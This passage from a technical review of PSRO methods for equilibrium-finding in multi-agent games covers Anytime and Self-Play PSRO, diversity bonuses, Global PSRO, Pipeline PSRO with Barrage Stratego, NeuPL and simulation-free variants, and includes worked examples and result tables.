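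They also tested a simpler safeguard, much like the one in McMahan's thesis, in which ordinary PSRO keeps the least exploitable restricted equilibrium found so far. It did only slightly worse than Anytime PSRO. In the A-B-C game, the safeguard would keep A in the second round, with an exploitability of 2 instead of 10/7.

### Adding a policy that randomises

Anytime PSRO prevents large increases in exploitability, but it may still need many rounds. In the earlier game with 101 strategies that each beat 50 others, it would have to find all 101, whereas a single policy that chose among them at random would solve the game at once.

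McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, try to add a policy closer to this ideal. While the opponent's best response trains against the player's mixture, the program trains an extra policy for the player against that response. The mixture includes the extra policy, so this policy and the opponent's response keep adapting to each other. Averaging the extra policy over the round gives a strategy that randomises among its successive versions and may roughly approximate an equilibrium strategy. The program adds both this average and the usual best response to the population. The extra policy learns mainly from games that the program plays anyway, so it requires more computation but no more games.

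Self-Play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than PSRO or Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker, small versions of Battleship and four-round rock-paper-scissors, often from the first round. It also did so in liar's dice with deep reinforcement learning. After five rounds of training in repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had much more weight in the final mixture than the ordinary best responses. That game suits the method especially well because playing at random is an equilibrium strategy. But adding only the last version of the extra policy, without averaging, gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that the randomisation helps.

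Self-Play PSRO's early advantage does not always last. McAleer and colleagues report that its exploitability tends to level off higher than Anytime PSRO's, because good weights are harder to find when one of the policies keeps changing. They suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but have no rule for when to switch.

### A better population or a better mixture

When exploitability rose from 2 to 10 in the A-B-C game, double oracle's population contained A and B, and a mixture of the two had an exploitability of 10/7, so the population itself had not become worse. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, point out that in every version of PSRO, the least exploitable mixture never gets worse as the population grows, whichever solver chose the additions. Exploitability may therefore rise only because the solver picked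 a bad mixture from a good population.

This matters because, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO research mainly aims to build a good restricted game with as few policies as possible. Judging each solver by the mixture it uses can misrepresent its progress towards this goal. Wang and colleagues give an example with three policies, X, Y and Z. Y beats X by 0.1, Z beats X by 3 and Y beats Z by 2. Starting from X, double oracle and fictitious play both add Z. Double oracle then plays only Z and has a summed exploitability of 4, while fictitious play mixes X and Z equally and has one of 3. Fictitious play seems to be ahead, although the two populations are identical.

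In the next round, double oracle adds Y and reaches equilibrium. Fictitious play gets Z again and adds nothing new, but its mixture shifts to one third X and two thirds Z, and its exploitability falls to 2.73. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the same rule to extract a mixture from every population. In Leduc poker, this narrowed but did not remove the advantage of projected replicator dynamics over double oracle.

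By this standard, much of the evidence for Anytime PSRO shows that it chooses safer mixtures, not that it finds better policies. Safer mixtures help a user who has to stop early, but that user could also run ordinary PSRO and find the least-exploitable mixture once at the end. The comparison between Self-Play PSRO and Anytime PSRO is more reliable because both choose their mixtures by regret minimization against a best response.

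In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) tested whether training against the least-exploitable mixture leads to better policies. They measured every population by the exploitability of its least-exploitable mixture. In Kuhn poker, training against this mixture was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points, but in other games, such as Colonel Blotto, it could be slower. They explain that the mixture may hardly change when a new policy joins the population, so the next best response is likely to resemble the last one.

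Wang and Wellman had more success with a target between the two extremes. Their solver, regularized replicator dynamics, starts from the uniform mixture and moves towards an equilibrium of the restricted game, but stops once the players' total gain from switching strategies within that game falls below a threshold. In Leduc poker, it improved faster than double oracle and projected replicator dynamics, even when they judged all three populations by the same rule. The resulting targets were less exploitable in the full game than the restricted equilibrium, and still changed enough between rounds to produce different responses. The best threshold in Leduc was 0.35, and stopping much earlier or later gave worse results.

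## Choosing which policy to add next, from diversity bonuses to Global PSRO

In standard PSRO, a new policy may beat the solver's mixture but barely improve the population. From 2019, several researchers tried to find more useful policies by rewarding them for being different from those already found. Global PSRO (2026) trains several candidates and adds the one that leaves the population hardest to exploit.

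### Playing to strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population to cover all the effective ways of playing a game. Each policy has a row of payoffs against the policies found so far, and they defined the gamescape as the set of rows that mixtures of policies can produce. Adding a policy with new strengths and weaknesses can enlarge the gamescape, but adding a duplicate, such as a second copy of scissors in rock-paper-scissors, does not.

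Their measure, effective diversity, counts only policies that the restricted game's equilibrium uses. If the equilibrium plays policy i with probability pᵢ, and φ(i, j) is what i earns against j, then

effective diversity = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins worth 1, and each pairing has probability 1/9, so the diversity is 1/3. If one policy beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that policy and the diversity is 0.

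To raise this number, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash response. Every policy in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium policies that the original beats or ties. Rock's successor, for example, trains against rock and scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as amplifying strengths and ignoring weaknesses. They argue that training rock against paper would make it more like scissors and make the population less varied.

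They tested the method on Colonel Blotto and on a continuous game in which players place servers to attract customers. With the same number of oracle calls, its populations beat those from self-play and from PSRO with either a Nash or a uniform solver. These results come from playing the populations against each other, so they do not show how far any population was from equilibrium.

### A game on which rectified Nash stops too early

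McAleer, Fox and colleagues proved in *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) that rectified Nash can stop without reaching an equilibrium, even with exact best responses. Their counterexample adds a fourth strategy, here called the joker, to rock-paper-scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
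| **Joker** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to play the joker. Starting from rock, rectified Nash adds paper and then scissors, and the restricted equilibrium then plays each with probability one third. Rock's successor now trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the joker earns 0.4, so the best response is another rock. Paper and scissors likewise produce only copies of themselves. The algorithm therefore stops without adding the joker, which earns 0.4 against any mixture of the three. Double oracle would add the joker here, because every other strategy earns 0 against the uniform mixture.

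Rectified Nash also rarely converged in the paper's random symmetric games, and it never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* had already reported poor results in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where the method did not even make the populations more diverse. It cautioned that rectified Nash was meant for symmetric games, and the two seats in poker have different roles. McAleer and colleagues made Leduc symmetric by training each policy to play both seats, but rectified Nash still did badly.

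### Rewarding unusual payoffs

Later methods kept the ordinary best response and added a bonus for novelty. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that weak policies are worth keeping because they may handle rare situations or lead to stronger policies later, so their diversity measure covers the whole population.

It treats each policy's row of payoffs as an arrow. Arrows that point in different directions span a large volume, and similar arrows span a small one. A determinantal point process is a way of drawing random subsets that favours those spanning large volumes, and the population's diversity is the average size of the subset drawn. If M is the payoff table and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, then

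diversity = Σₖ λₖ / (1 + λₖ)

Suppose two policies earn (1, 0) and (0, 1) against the same two opponents. Both eigenvalues are 1, so the diversity is 1. If both instead earn (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the diversity falls to 2/3. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that maximising this measure enlarges the gamescape. In tests on tens of games, their methods were never more exploitable than the other PSRO solvers, and were usually less exploitable.

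Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, measure how far a new policy's payoffs lie from anything that the existing policies can produce:

bonus = min ‖Mᵀβ − m‖²

Here m is the new policy's row of payoffs, and the minimum runs over all mixtures β of the existing policies. Suppose there are two existing policies, which earn (1, −1) and (−1, 1) against two opponents. A new policy that beats both opponents earns (1, 1). The nearest mixture earns (0, 0), so the bonus is 2. But a new policy that loses to both opponents earns (−1, −1), which is just as far from (0, 0), so it gets the same bonus.

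Liu and colleagues add this bonus to the ordinary payoff, so losses still count against a policy. They use a second bonus for visiting situations and choosing actions that the current equilibrium players do not. The result depends on how the bonuses are weighted. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that, without careful tuning, payoff-based bonuses encourage a player to lose on purpose.

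### Different payoffs without a better population

Yao and colleagues also question the goal of enlarging the gamescape. They judge a population by its population exploitability (PE), which is the exploitability of the least-exploitable mixture it contains:

PE(population) = min exploitability(σ), over all mixtures σ of its policies

They average the two players' gains rather than adding them. PE is zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium.

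They prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering PE. In their example, player 2 chooses rock, paper or scissors. Player 1 has the same three moves plus a strong version of each, which beats the ordinary version instead of tying with it. So far, player 1 has found scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and player 2 has found only rock and paper.

| Policy added for player 1 | Payoffs against rock and paper | Larger gamescape? | Player 1's best guaranteed payoff | PE |
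|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 and −1 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strong scissors | −1 and 1 | No | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Strong scissors earns the same as ordinary scissors against rock and paper. Its advantage is that it beats scissors, which player 2 has not found yet, so a measure computed from the restricted game's payoffs cannot detect this advantage. The half-and-half policy has unusual payoffs, but it is not useful because strong rock always does at least as well.

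### Rewarding unusual behaviour

Yao and colleagues therefore reward differences in behaviour instead of payoffs. Their oracle looks for the policy π that maximises

u(π, σ) + λ min D(π, π′)

where u(π, σ) is the payoff against the opponent's mixture σ, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The minimum runs over every mixture π′ of the player's existing policies. D compares the two policies' action probabilities at each information state reached in play, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

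Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / π′(a))

and averages the results. If the new policy always bets in a situation where the closest mixture bets half of the time, the divergence there is ln 2, or about 0.69. Finding the closest mixture exactly is slow, so the program samples some mixtures and uses the closest of those.

Adding a policy can never raise PE, whichever policy it is, and only in this sense is the paper right that more diversity of this kind guarantees a better approximation to equilibrium. In the example above, the half-and-half policy is not a mixture of player 1's existing policies, so it would also earn a behaviour bonus, yet adding it leaves PE at 0.40. The paper's more useful result is that the method stops only at an equilibrium if the oracle optimises exactly, which rectified Nash does not ensure.

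In Leduc poker, the method reached lower PE than PSRO, rectified Nash and Pipeline PSRO (a parallel version of PSRO). In Goofspiel with eight cards, it won 58% of games against PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash. The best value of λ differed between games, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

### Why the restricted game's payoffs are not enough

Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses PE itself to choose new policies. It trains several policies and compares them. Self-Play PSRO, by McAleer and colleagues, has a similar aim, but it tries to train the policy that would lower PE the most.

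Zhang and colleagues begin with a theorem about solvers that use only the restricted game's payoffs, including the Nash and uniform solvers, projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies on which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

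The proof builds the game one strategy at a time. The solver's mixture depends only on payoffs already in the table, so one can compute it before choosing the next strategy's payoffs. Each new strategy beats all the earlier ones and is the best response to the current mixture, but not to any earlier mixture. The last strategy beats all the others and is the equilibrium, so PSRO reaches it only after adding every other strategy. Alternatively, the solver may keep choosing mixtures whose best responses are already in the population, as it would if it always trained against the oldest policy. Starting from rock, such a solver would get paper every time.

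A companion theorem shows that some of these games are slow only because of the solver. For any odd number S up to N, there is a game of this kind with an equilibrium that uses S strategies, and a different solver needs at most S + 2 rounds on it. With 100 strategies and S = 1, that is at most 3 rounds instead of 99. Nobody could use the faster solver in practice, because designing it requires the full game's payoffs, but the theorem shows that better mixtures of the same early policies would have led directly to the equilibrium.

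Some hard games have no such shortcut. In the bigger-number game, no choice of mixture lets a player advance by more than one number at a time.

### Training sixteen candidates

Each round of Global PSRO starts with an exploration phase, in which the program forms 16 mixtures of the current population. One comes from an ordinary solver, which in the experiments computes the Nash equilibrium of the restricted game. The program draws the other 15 uniformly at random from all possible mixtures, then trains a best response to each of the 16.

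Random draws are useful because a small change to a mixture usually doesn't change the best response to it. The possible mixtures therefore divide into regions within which the best response is the same, and a modest number of draws is likely to reach the larger regions.

| Probability of rock in the mixture | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Scissors |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | Joker |
| Above 0.4 | Paper |

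Double oracle trains against paper alone, so it adds scissors. Each random mixture has a 10% chance of leading to the joker, so the chance that at least one of 15 leads to it is 79%.

Training 16 separate neural networks per round would take too much simulation, so Global PSRO trains a single network that receives a mixture as an extra input and can respond differently to each mixture. Fixing that input gives one candidate policy. All 16 candidates benefit from the basic skills the network learns. In 13-card Goofspiel, they share 2.4 million steps of simulated play, the amount that ordinary PSRO uses to train one policy.

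### Choosing among the candidates

For each candidate, the selection phase estimates what PE would be if that candidate joined the population. In the joker game, adding scissors would leave PE at 0.4, because the joker would still win 0.4 against every mixture. Adding the joker would lower PE to 0, so the program would choose the joker.

In a large game, the program estimates PE as Anytime PSRO does, by regret minimization against a best response. Each candidate has its own mixture and opponent, and the 16 opponents share a second network. At the end, the program adds the best candidate and the opponent policy trained to evaluate it. Anytime PSRO would add the same opponent policy to the population expanded with that candidate.

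These estimates can be too low, because a badly trained opponent makes a population look safe. Zhang and colleagues correct for this when a candidate receives little weight in its own mixture. Such a mixture consists almost entirely of old policies, so its true exploitability cannot be much lower than the old population's PE. If the estimate is much lower, the opponent is probably weak. The corrected score is

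score = estimated PE + (1 − w) × (old PE − g)

where w is the candidate's weight in the new mixture, old PE is the estimate for the population before the addition, and g is what the new opponent earns against the old population's mixture.

Suppose the old PE is 0.30 and two candidates have opponents that each earn 0.20 against the old mixture. The first candidate has an estimated PE of 0.22 and a weight of 0.05, so its score is 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.315. The second has an estimated PE of 0.25 and a weight of 0.6, so its score is 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.29. The program chooses the second because its score is lower, even though its estimated PE is higher.

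With exact best responses, this procedure still reaches an equilibrium whenever PSRO with the ordinary solver would. On the games from the companion theorem, Zhang and colleagues also bound the expected number of policies it adds. With 16 mixtures, the bound is

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)¹⁵)

or N − 1 if that is smaller. Here c is a lower limit on the chance that a random mixture leads to any given missing equilibrium strategy. If S = 1 and c = 0.1, the bound is about 4.5 policies. If c = 0.001, the formula gives about 136, so for a game with 100 strategies the bound is 99, the same as for the slow solver. Users will not know c in advance.

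In the bigger-number game, Global PSRO can raise the largest number by at most two per round, one for the candidate and one for the opponent policy, so it would still take exponentially long on the version with binary digits.

### Results in 13-card Goofspiel

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of liar's dice, and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. Every method had the same number of simulated steps, including those Global PSRO used to evaluate candidates. This number excluded the steps for the final measurement of PE, which served only to compare the results. The figures are averages over four runs.

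The table shows estimated PE in 13-card Goofspiel, the largest game. NeuPL is a version of PSRO that stores its population in one shared network. "Behaviour bonus" is the method of Yao and colleagues.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
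| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Behaviour bonus, Nash | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Behaviour bonus, uniform | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

After 153.6 million steps, Global PSRO's PE was about a quarter of that of PSRO with a Nash solver and about a third of that of NeuPL with α-Rank, the next-best method. NeuPL was ahead at 19.2 million steps, but by 38.4 million Global PSRO's PE had reached 0.160, lower than that of PSRO with any solver at the end of training.

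These values are estimates from a longer run of regret minimization against a best response, so they may be too low if the opponent trained poorly. They are also noisy. Global PSRO's figure rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, although true PE cannot rise as a population grows. An error of about 0.03 would not account for its final lead of 0.086 over NeuPL. Equal numbers of simulated steps also don't mean equal computing time, because Global PSRO updates 16 mixtures in each round.

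At 19.2 million steps, the behaviour bonus had made PSRO worse with all four solvers, but by the end it had improved the results with all but the Nash solver. Zhang and colleagues also added a behaviour bonus to the training of Global PSRO's candidates. This helped most in Leduc poker and had smaller or inconsistent effects elsewhere, which suggests that diversity is more useful for producing candidates than for choosing between them.

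### What the selection step contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or replacing them one at a time in the four smaller games. Performance fell most when the method used only the Nash solver's mixture, which left nothing to choose between, and when it generated all 16 candidates but picked one at random. A varied set of candidates is therefore not enough without a good way to choose among them. Global PSRO also beat every version of NeuPL by the end of training, so the shared network does not explain the whole improvement.

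Removing the correction for low-weight candidates also made the results worse, and so did replacing the random mixtures with small variations on the Nash solver's choice. Using exact PE values to select candidates improved the results only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to guide most choices in these games.

In Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash solver did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues explain that in such a small game the restricted game soon resembles the full one, so looking beyond it helps little.

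The method covers only two-player zero-sum games. There, a player can find a least-exploitable mixture by preparing for the worst opponent, since whatever the opponent gains the player loses. With more players or partly shared interests, this no longer works and PE is much harder to compute. Zhang and colleagues leave such games to future work and suggest that these games may need a different measure of a population's quality.

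## Barrage Stratego and the cost of training many best responses

PSRO uses simulated games to train new replies and to fill in the payoff table by playing the new policies against the old ones. Either step can make it too slow for a large game. In 2020, McAleer and colleagues cut the training time with Pipeline PSRO, which trains several replies at once, and used it to build a program for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Later methods share learning between policies, do without the payoff table, or train every player's reply on the same games.

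### Counting both costs

For the poker experiments in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained each response for 10,000 games and simulated 1,000 games for each pair of policies. The table below applies these settings to two players who each start with one untrained policy and add one policy per round.

| Policies per player | Training games, latest round | Payoff-table games, latest round | Training games, whole run | Payoff-table games, whole run |
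|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 199,000 | 1,980,000 | 10,000,000 |

Training takes the same number of games in every round, but the number of new cells in the payoff table keeps growing. Filling those cells takes about as many games as training when each player adds a tenth policy, and ten times as many by the hundredth.

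Extra players make the table grow faster. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four players who each add a tenth policy. This creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new cells. Filling them takes about 3.4 million games at 1,000 per cell, while training all four replies takes 40,000 games at 10,000 each. The paper calls simulation the main bottleneck in PSRO, which is true when replies are quick to learn, but training takes up a larger share of the work in games where each reply takes much longer.

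### A pipeline of workers

Ordinary PSRO cannot start training a reply until the previous one is finished, because the previous one is part of the target. Pipeline PSRO starts later replies early. Its population contains fixed policies, which no longer learn, and active policies, each with its own worker. The active policies form a sequence of levels:

1. The lowest active policy trains against the equilibrium mixture of the fixed policies.
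2. Each higher policy trains against the equilibrium mixture of the fixed policies and the active ones below it. The program updates this mixture from time to time.
3. When the lowest active policy stops improving by more than a set amount over a set period, the program freezes it. The next policy up becomes the lowest, and a new one starts at the top.

Suppose the only fixed policy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, and there are two workers. The first gradually learns paper. Once it plays paper more than two thirds of the time and rock otherwise, scissors is the best response to it, so the second worker starts learning scissors. By the time the program freezes paper, the second worker has done much of its training.

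In Pipeline PSRO, the lowest active policy always trains against the same fixed target that ordinary PSRO would use. The policies above it only begin training earlier than they otherwise would. With exact best responses, Pipeline PSRO therefore adds the same policies as double oracle and reaches an equilibrium for the same reason. McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be smaller than the number of workers, because the higher policies spend part of their training on opponents that later change.

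### Why Deep Cognitive Hierarchies can fail

Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), the parallel method from 2017, also trains several levels at once, but it fixes their number in advance and never freezes them. McAleer and colleagues criticize DCH with two arguments and a set of experiments. The only counterexample they work through is the joker game, on which rectified Nash fails.

A DCH user may choose too few levels. In the bigger-number game, if level 0 always picks 0 and each level learns the best response to the levels below, five more levels reach only 5. An opponent can then win 2 points by picking 6, and further training will not help. Pipeline PSRO can keep adding policies with the same few workers, whereas DCH might need hundreds of workers for a game like Barrage Stratego.

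The other problem is that lower levels may keep changing. Suppose three levels have settled on rock, paper and scissors. Against an equal mixture of the three, every reply earns 0, so a tiny error in the estimated mixture determines what the next level learns. A new estimate may change that level, and every level above it must then adapt. Freezing prevents this, because new estimates can't change a policy once it is frozen.

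On random payoff tables, DCH almost never converged when each level switched straight to an exact best response at every step, although McAleer and colleagues had expected it to behave like double oracle. Randomness in computing the equilibrium kept changing the lower levels. DCH did converge when they gradually reduced the size of each update, but this could be slow, and they warn that such a schedule is hard to tune with deep reinforcement learning.

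### Results in small games

The main test of Pipeline PSRO on payoff tables used five random symmetric games with 60 strategies each. At each step, the policies moved part of the way towards an exact best response, so the results did not depend on how well a neural network learned. Pipeline PSRO approached equilibrium much faster than DCH, rectified Nash, self-play and ordinary PSRO. It also beat a simpler parallel version in which every worker trains separately against the same mixture. In further tests with 15 to 120 strategies and 4 to 16 workers, it always did at least as well as the other methods, and its lead seemed to grow with the size of the game.

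In Leduc poker, each parallel method used three workers. Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4, averaged over the two players, almost twice as fast as the simpler parallel version. DCH and rectified Nash never reached low exploitability. But 0.4 is a loose standard, since neural fictitious self-play reached 0.06 in 2016.

### Barrage Stratego in 2020

Barrage is a smaller version of Stratego, played on the same ten-by-ten board with two blocked areas in the middle. Each player has eight pieces instead of the full game's 40: a marshal, a general, a miner, two scouts, a spy, a bomb and a flag. Each player secretly places these on the nearest four rows, which allows about 1.55 trillion arrangements. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving them without a move.

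McAleer and colleagues estimate the size of Barrage Stratego's game tree at about 10⁵⁰. They trained one population whose policies could play either side, and tested it against every existing Barrage program.

| Opponent | Pipeline PSRO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 81% |
| Celsius | 70% |
| Vixen | 69% |
| Celsius 1.1 | 65% |
| Average | 71% |

These results, after 820,000 games, were the best for any Barrage program at the time. But the opponents were weak because, according to the paper, Barrage programs of that period could not beat even intermediate human players.

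Beating fixed opponents is also poor evidence of low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" wins every game against "always rock" but has the highest possible exploitability. None of the four programs had been trained to exploit Pipeline PSRO.

The paper's more relevant measurement is how much each new reply won against the mixture it trained on. This amount fell during training, as expected if the population was becoming harder to exploit, but it would also fall if the learner became worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

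### Stronger Stratego programs since 2020

The strongest later programs do not use PSRO. DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned full Stratego through self-play. To prevent cycling, its training algorithm uses a reference policy to change the rewards, then trains until the policy settles in this modified game. The resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

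DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the best players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It also learns through self-play. Early in training it makes large updates and pulls the policy strongly towards random moves, which keeps learning from cycling or diverging. It then reduces the size of the updates and the strength of the pull. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out each possible move and uses the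 results to adjust its choice.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Training it cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. A version for Barrage played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players.

| Opponent | World rank | Search during play | Wins | Losses | Draws |
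|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

These matches are a better test of exploitability than games against other programs. The players knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to them, so they could exploit any weakness they found repeatedly. Niemeijer had played 50 games against the same way of arranging pieces before the second series, but lost it by a wider margin. Still, a strong human is not an exact best response, and nobody can compute one for a game of this size.

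Ataraxos also won 97 to 99 of 100 games, apparently of full Stratego, against each of the four programs that Pipeline PSRO had faced. Sokota and colleagues conclude that these opponents are useful only as a sanity check.

PSRO might still be able to reach the same level. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games for full Stratego, about 200 times as many as Pipeline PSRO had played at Barrage, and its developers did not compare the two methods with equal training. But its success shows that a program can become very strong at a game with a huge amount of hidden information without keeping a population of policies.

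### One network for the whole population

Pipeline PSRO saves time by using more workers, but each new policy still must learn basic skills from scratch. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) puts the whole population into one neural network that receives the target mixture as an extra input, as in Global PSRO. The mixture enters only near the output, so all policies share the layers that interpret the game.

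NeuPL also removes the need to decide when a policy is finished. A learner that has stopped improving may have found a best response, or it may only be stuck for a while, and freezing it too early adds a weak policy to the population. NeuPL keeps training all the policies instead. The user sets a maximum number of policies, but the network develops another distinct one only when the solver produces a new target mixture. Another network estimates the payoff table from training data, with 30% of the games set aside to keep those estimates accurate.

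The main experiment used running-with-scissors, in which players walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors items while seeing only a small area in front of them. At the end, the game compares what they collected. A NeuPL population of up to eight policies beat eight-policy populations from four versions of PSRO, even when PSRO had made twice as many network updates. In another test, a new network trained from scratch failed to beat the equilibrium of the first four or seven NeuPL policies, but networks that inherited layers from the trained NeuPL network succeeded.

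The paper does not express this advantage as a speed-up factor. Its score does not measure exploitability either, because it comes from matches between the best mixtures of two populations. In the earlier Goofspiel comparison with Global PSRO, however, NeuPL with the α-Rank solver finished with a less exploitable population than ordinary PSRO.

NeuPL's convergence proof assumes that every target has one best response and that the learner finds it exactly. Under these assumptions, the first policy is fixed, so the second settles, then the third, and so on. Like DCH, NeuPL does not freeze its lower levels, but assuming a single best response rules out the ties that made DCH unstable. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a successor, Simplex-NeuPL, which sometimes trains against random mixtures to prepare the network for a wider range of opponents.

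### Learning without the payoff table

Much like Anytime PSRO, Efficient PSRO, by Zhou and colleagues, avoids the payoff table by using results from the training games to adjust the opponent's mixture. It adds a pipeline of workers and a method for choosing starting weights when the opponent's population grows, so the mixture does not restart from equal weights.

In Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues report that Efficient PSRO reaches exploitability similar to that of other PSRO methods, with less than a tenth of the games and less than a fiftieth of the running time of versions without parallel training. The reduction in games depends heavily on the settings. By the paper's count, with one reply per round, a 100-policy run of ordinary PSRO uses 1 million games for training and 10 million for the payoff table. Removing the table alone could explain a tenfold reduction, which would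 have been smaller with fewer simulated games per pair of policies. Parallel training also contributes to the shorter running time. Efficient PSRO works only for two players.

With this approach, if each reply trains for a fixed number of games, it plays fewer games against each opponent as the population grows. The results become noisier, which makes the mixture harder to adjust. Simulation-Free PSRO, from January 2026, therefore limits the population (to 30 policies in the experiments) and removes a policy whenever a new one would exceed the limit.

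To choose which policy to remove, the program builds a rough payoff table from results recorded during training. It finds the table's equilibrium, sets aside the policies that equilibrium uses, and repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. It then removes the least-used policy from the last group. In a population of rock, paper, scissors and a spare strategy that loses to all three, the first group contains rock, paper and scissors and the last contains only the spare, so the program removes the spare. Removing the policy with the lowest average payoff instead could be a mistake, because that policy may be the only one that beats the strongest opponent.

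| Game | Time taken by PSRO divided by time taken by Simulation-Free PSRO | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2.58 | 61% |
| Goofspiel, two players | 1.81 | 45% |
| Goofspiel, three players | 6.23 | 84% |

In two-player games, exploitability was also lower than with ordinary PSRO, Anytime PSRO and PSRO with a behaviour bonus. In three-player Goofspiel, Liu and colleagues used a skill rating from matches because exploitability took too long to compute. Removing policies at random, or not removing any, made the results in Leduc much worse.

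To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues evaluated each one at the Nash equilibrium of its final population. Computing that equilibrium accurately requires the payoff table that their method avoids, so a user who relied on the rough table might get a more exploitable player than these accuracy figures suggest. Liu and colleagues list the choice of a final mixture as an unsolved problem.

The limit on the population also removes PSRO's usual guarantee. In the earlier game with 101 strategies that each beat 50 others, the only equilibrium uses all 101, so a population of 30 policies that each play a single strategy cannot represent that equilibrium.

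### Sharing games between players

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, February 2026) reduces the number of training games. Ordinary PSRO trains each player's best response in a separate set of games, while the other players follow their mixtures. The new method has all players follow their mixtures in one set of games, then trains every best response on the record of those games. This divides the number of training games by the number of players.

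The record contains only what the current mixtures do, so if no policy ever raises with a jack, it cannot show what such a raise would earn, even if raising would be the best response. In Kuhn poker the games covered every situation, and the method stayed close to ordinary PSRO, but in Leduc poker it stopped improving at a higher exploitability.

Bighashdel and colleagues tested several remedies in Leduc:

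- **Caution:** a reply may depart from the current mixture only where the data contain enough examples. This helped only a little, even when the researchers picked the best threshold in each round after seeing the results.
- **Random moves:** players sometimes act at random while the program collects data. This worked best at a rate of 10%. Above 40%, it did worse than the method without a remedy.
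- **Targeted exploration:** players sometimes follow the reply that is still in training, which provides more data about promising moves. At a rate of 50%, this came close to PSRO's accuracy with half of its training games.
- **Occasional separate training:** the program adds a round of ordinary PSRO every tenth round. Combined with targeted exploration, this matched PSRO's accuracy. Over 100 rounds it needs 1.1 million training games instead of 2 million.

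Exploration changes the mixtures, so the replies no longer train against exactly the right target. The paper bounds the resulting error for two-player zero-sum games. If players explore with probability δ, payoffs span a range R, and each reply is within ε of the best response to the altered mixture, then no player can gain more than

ε + 2Rδ

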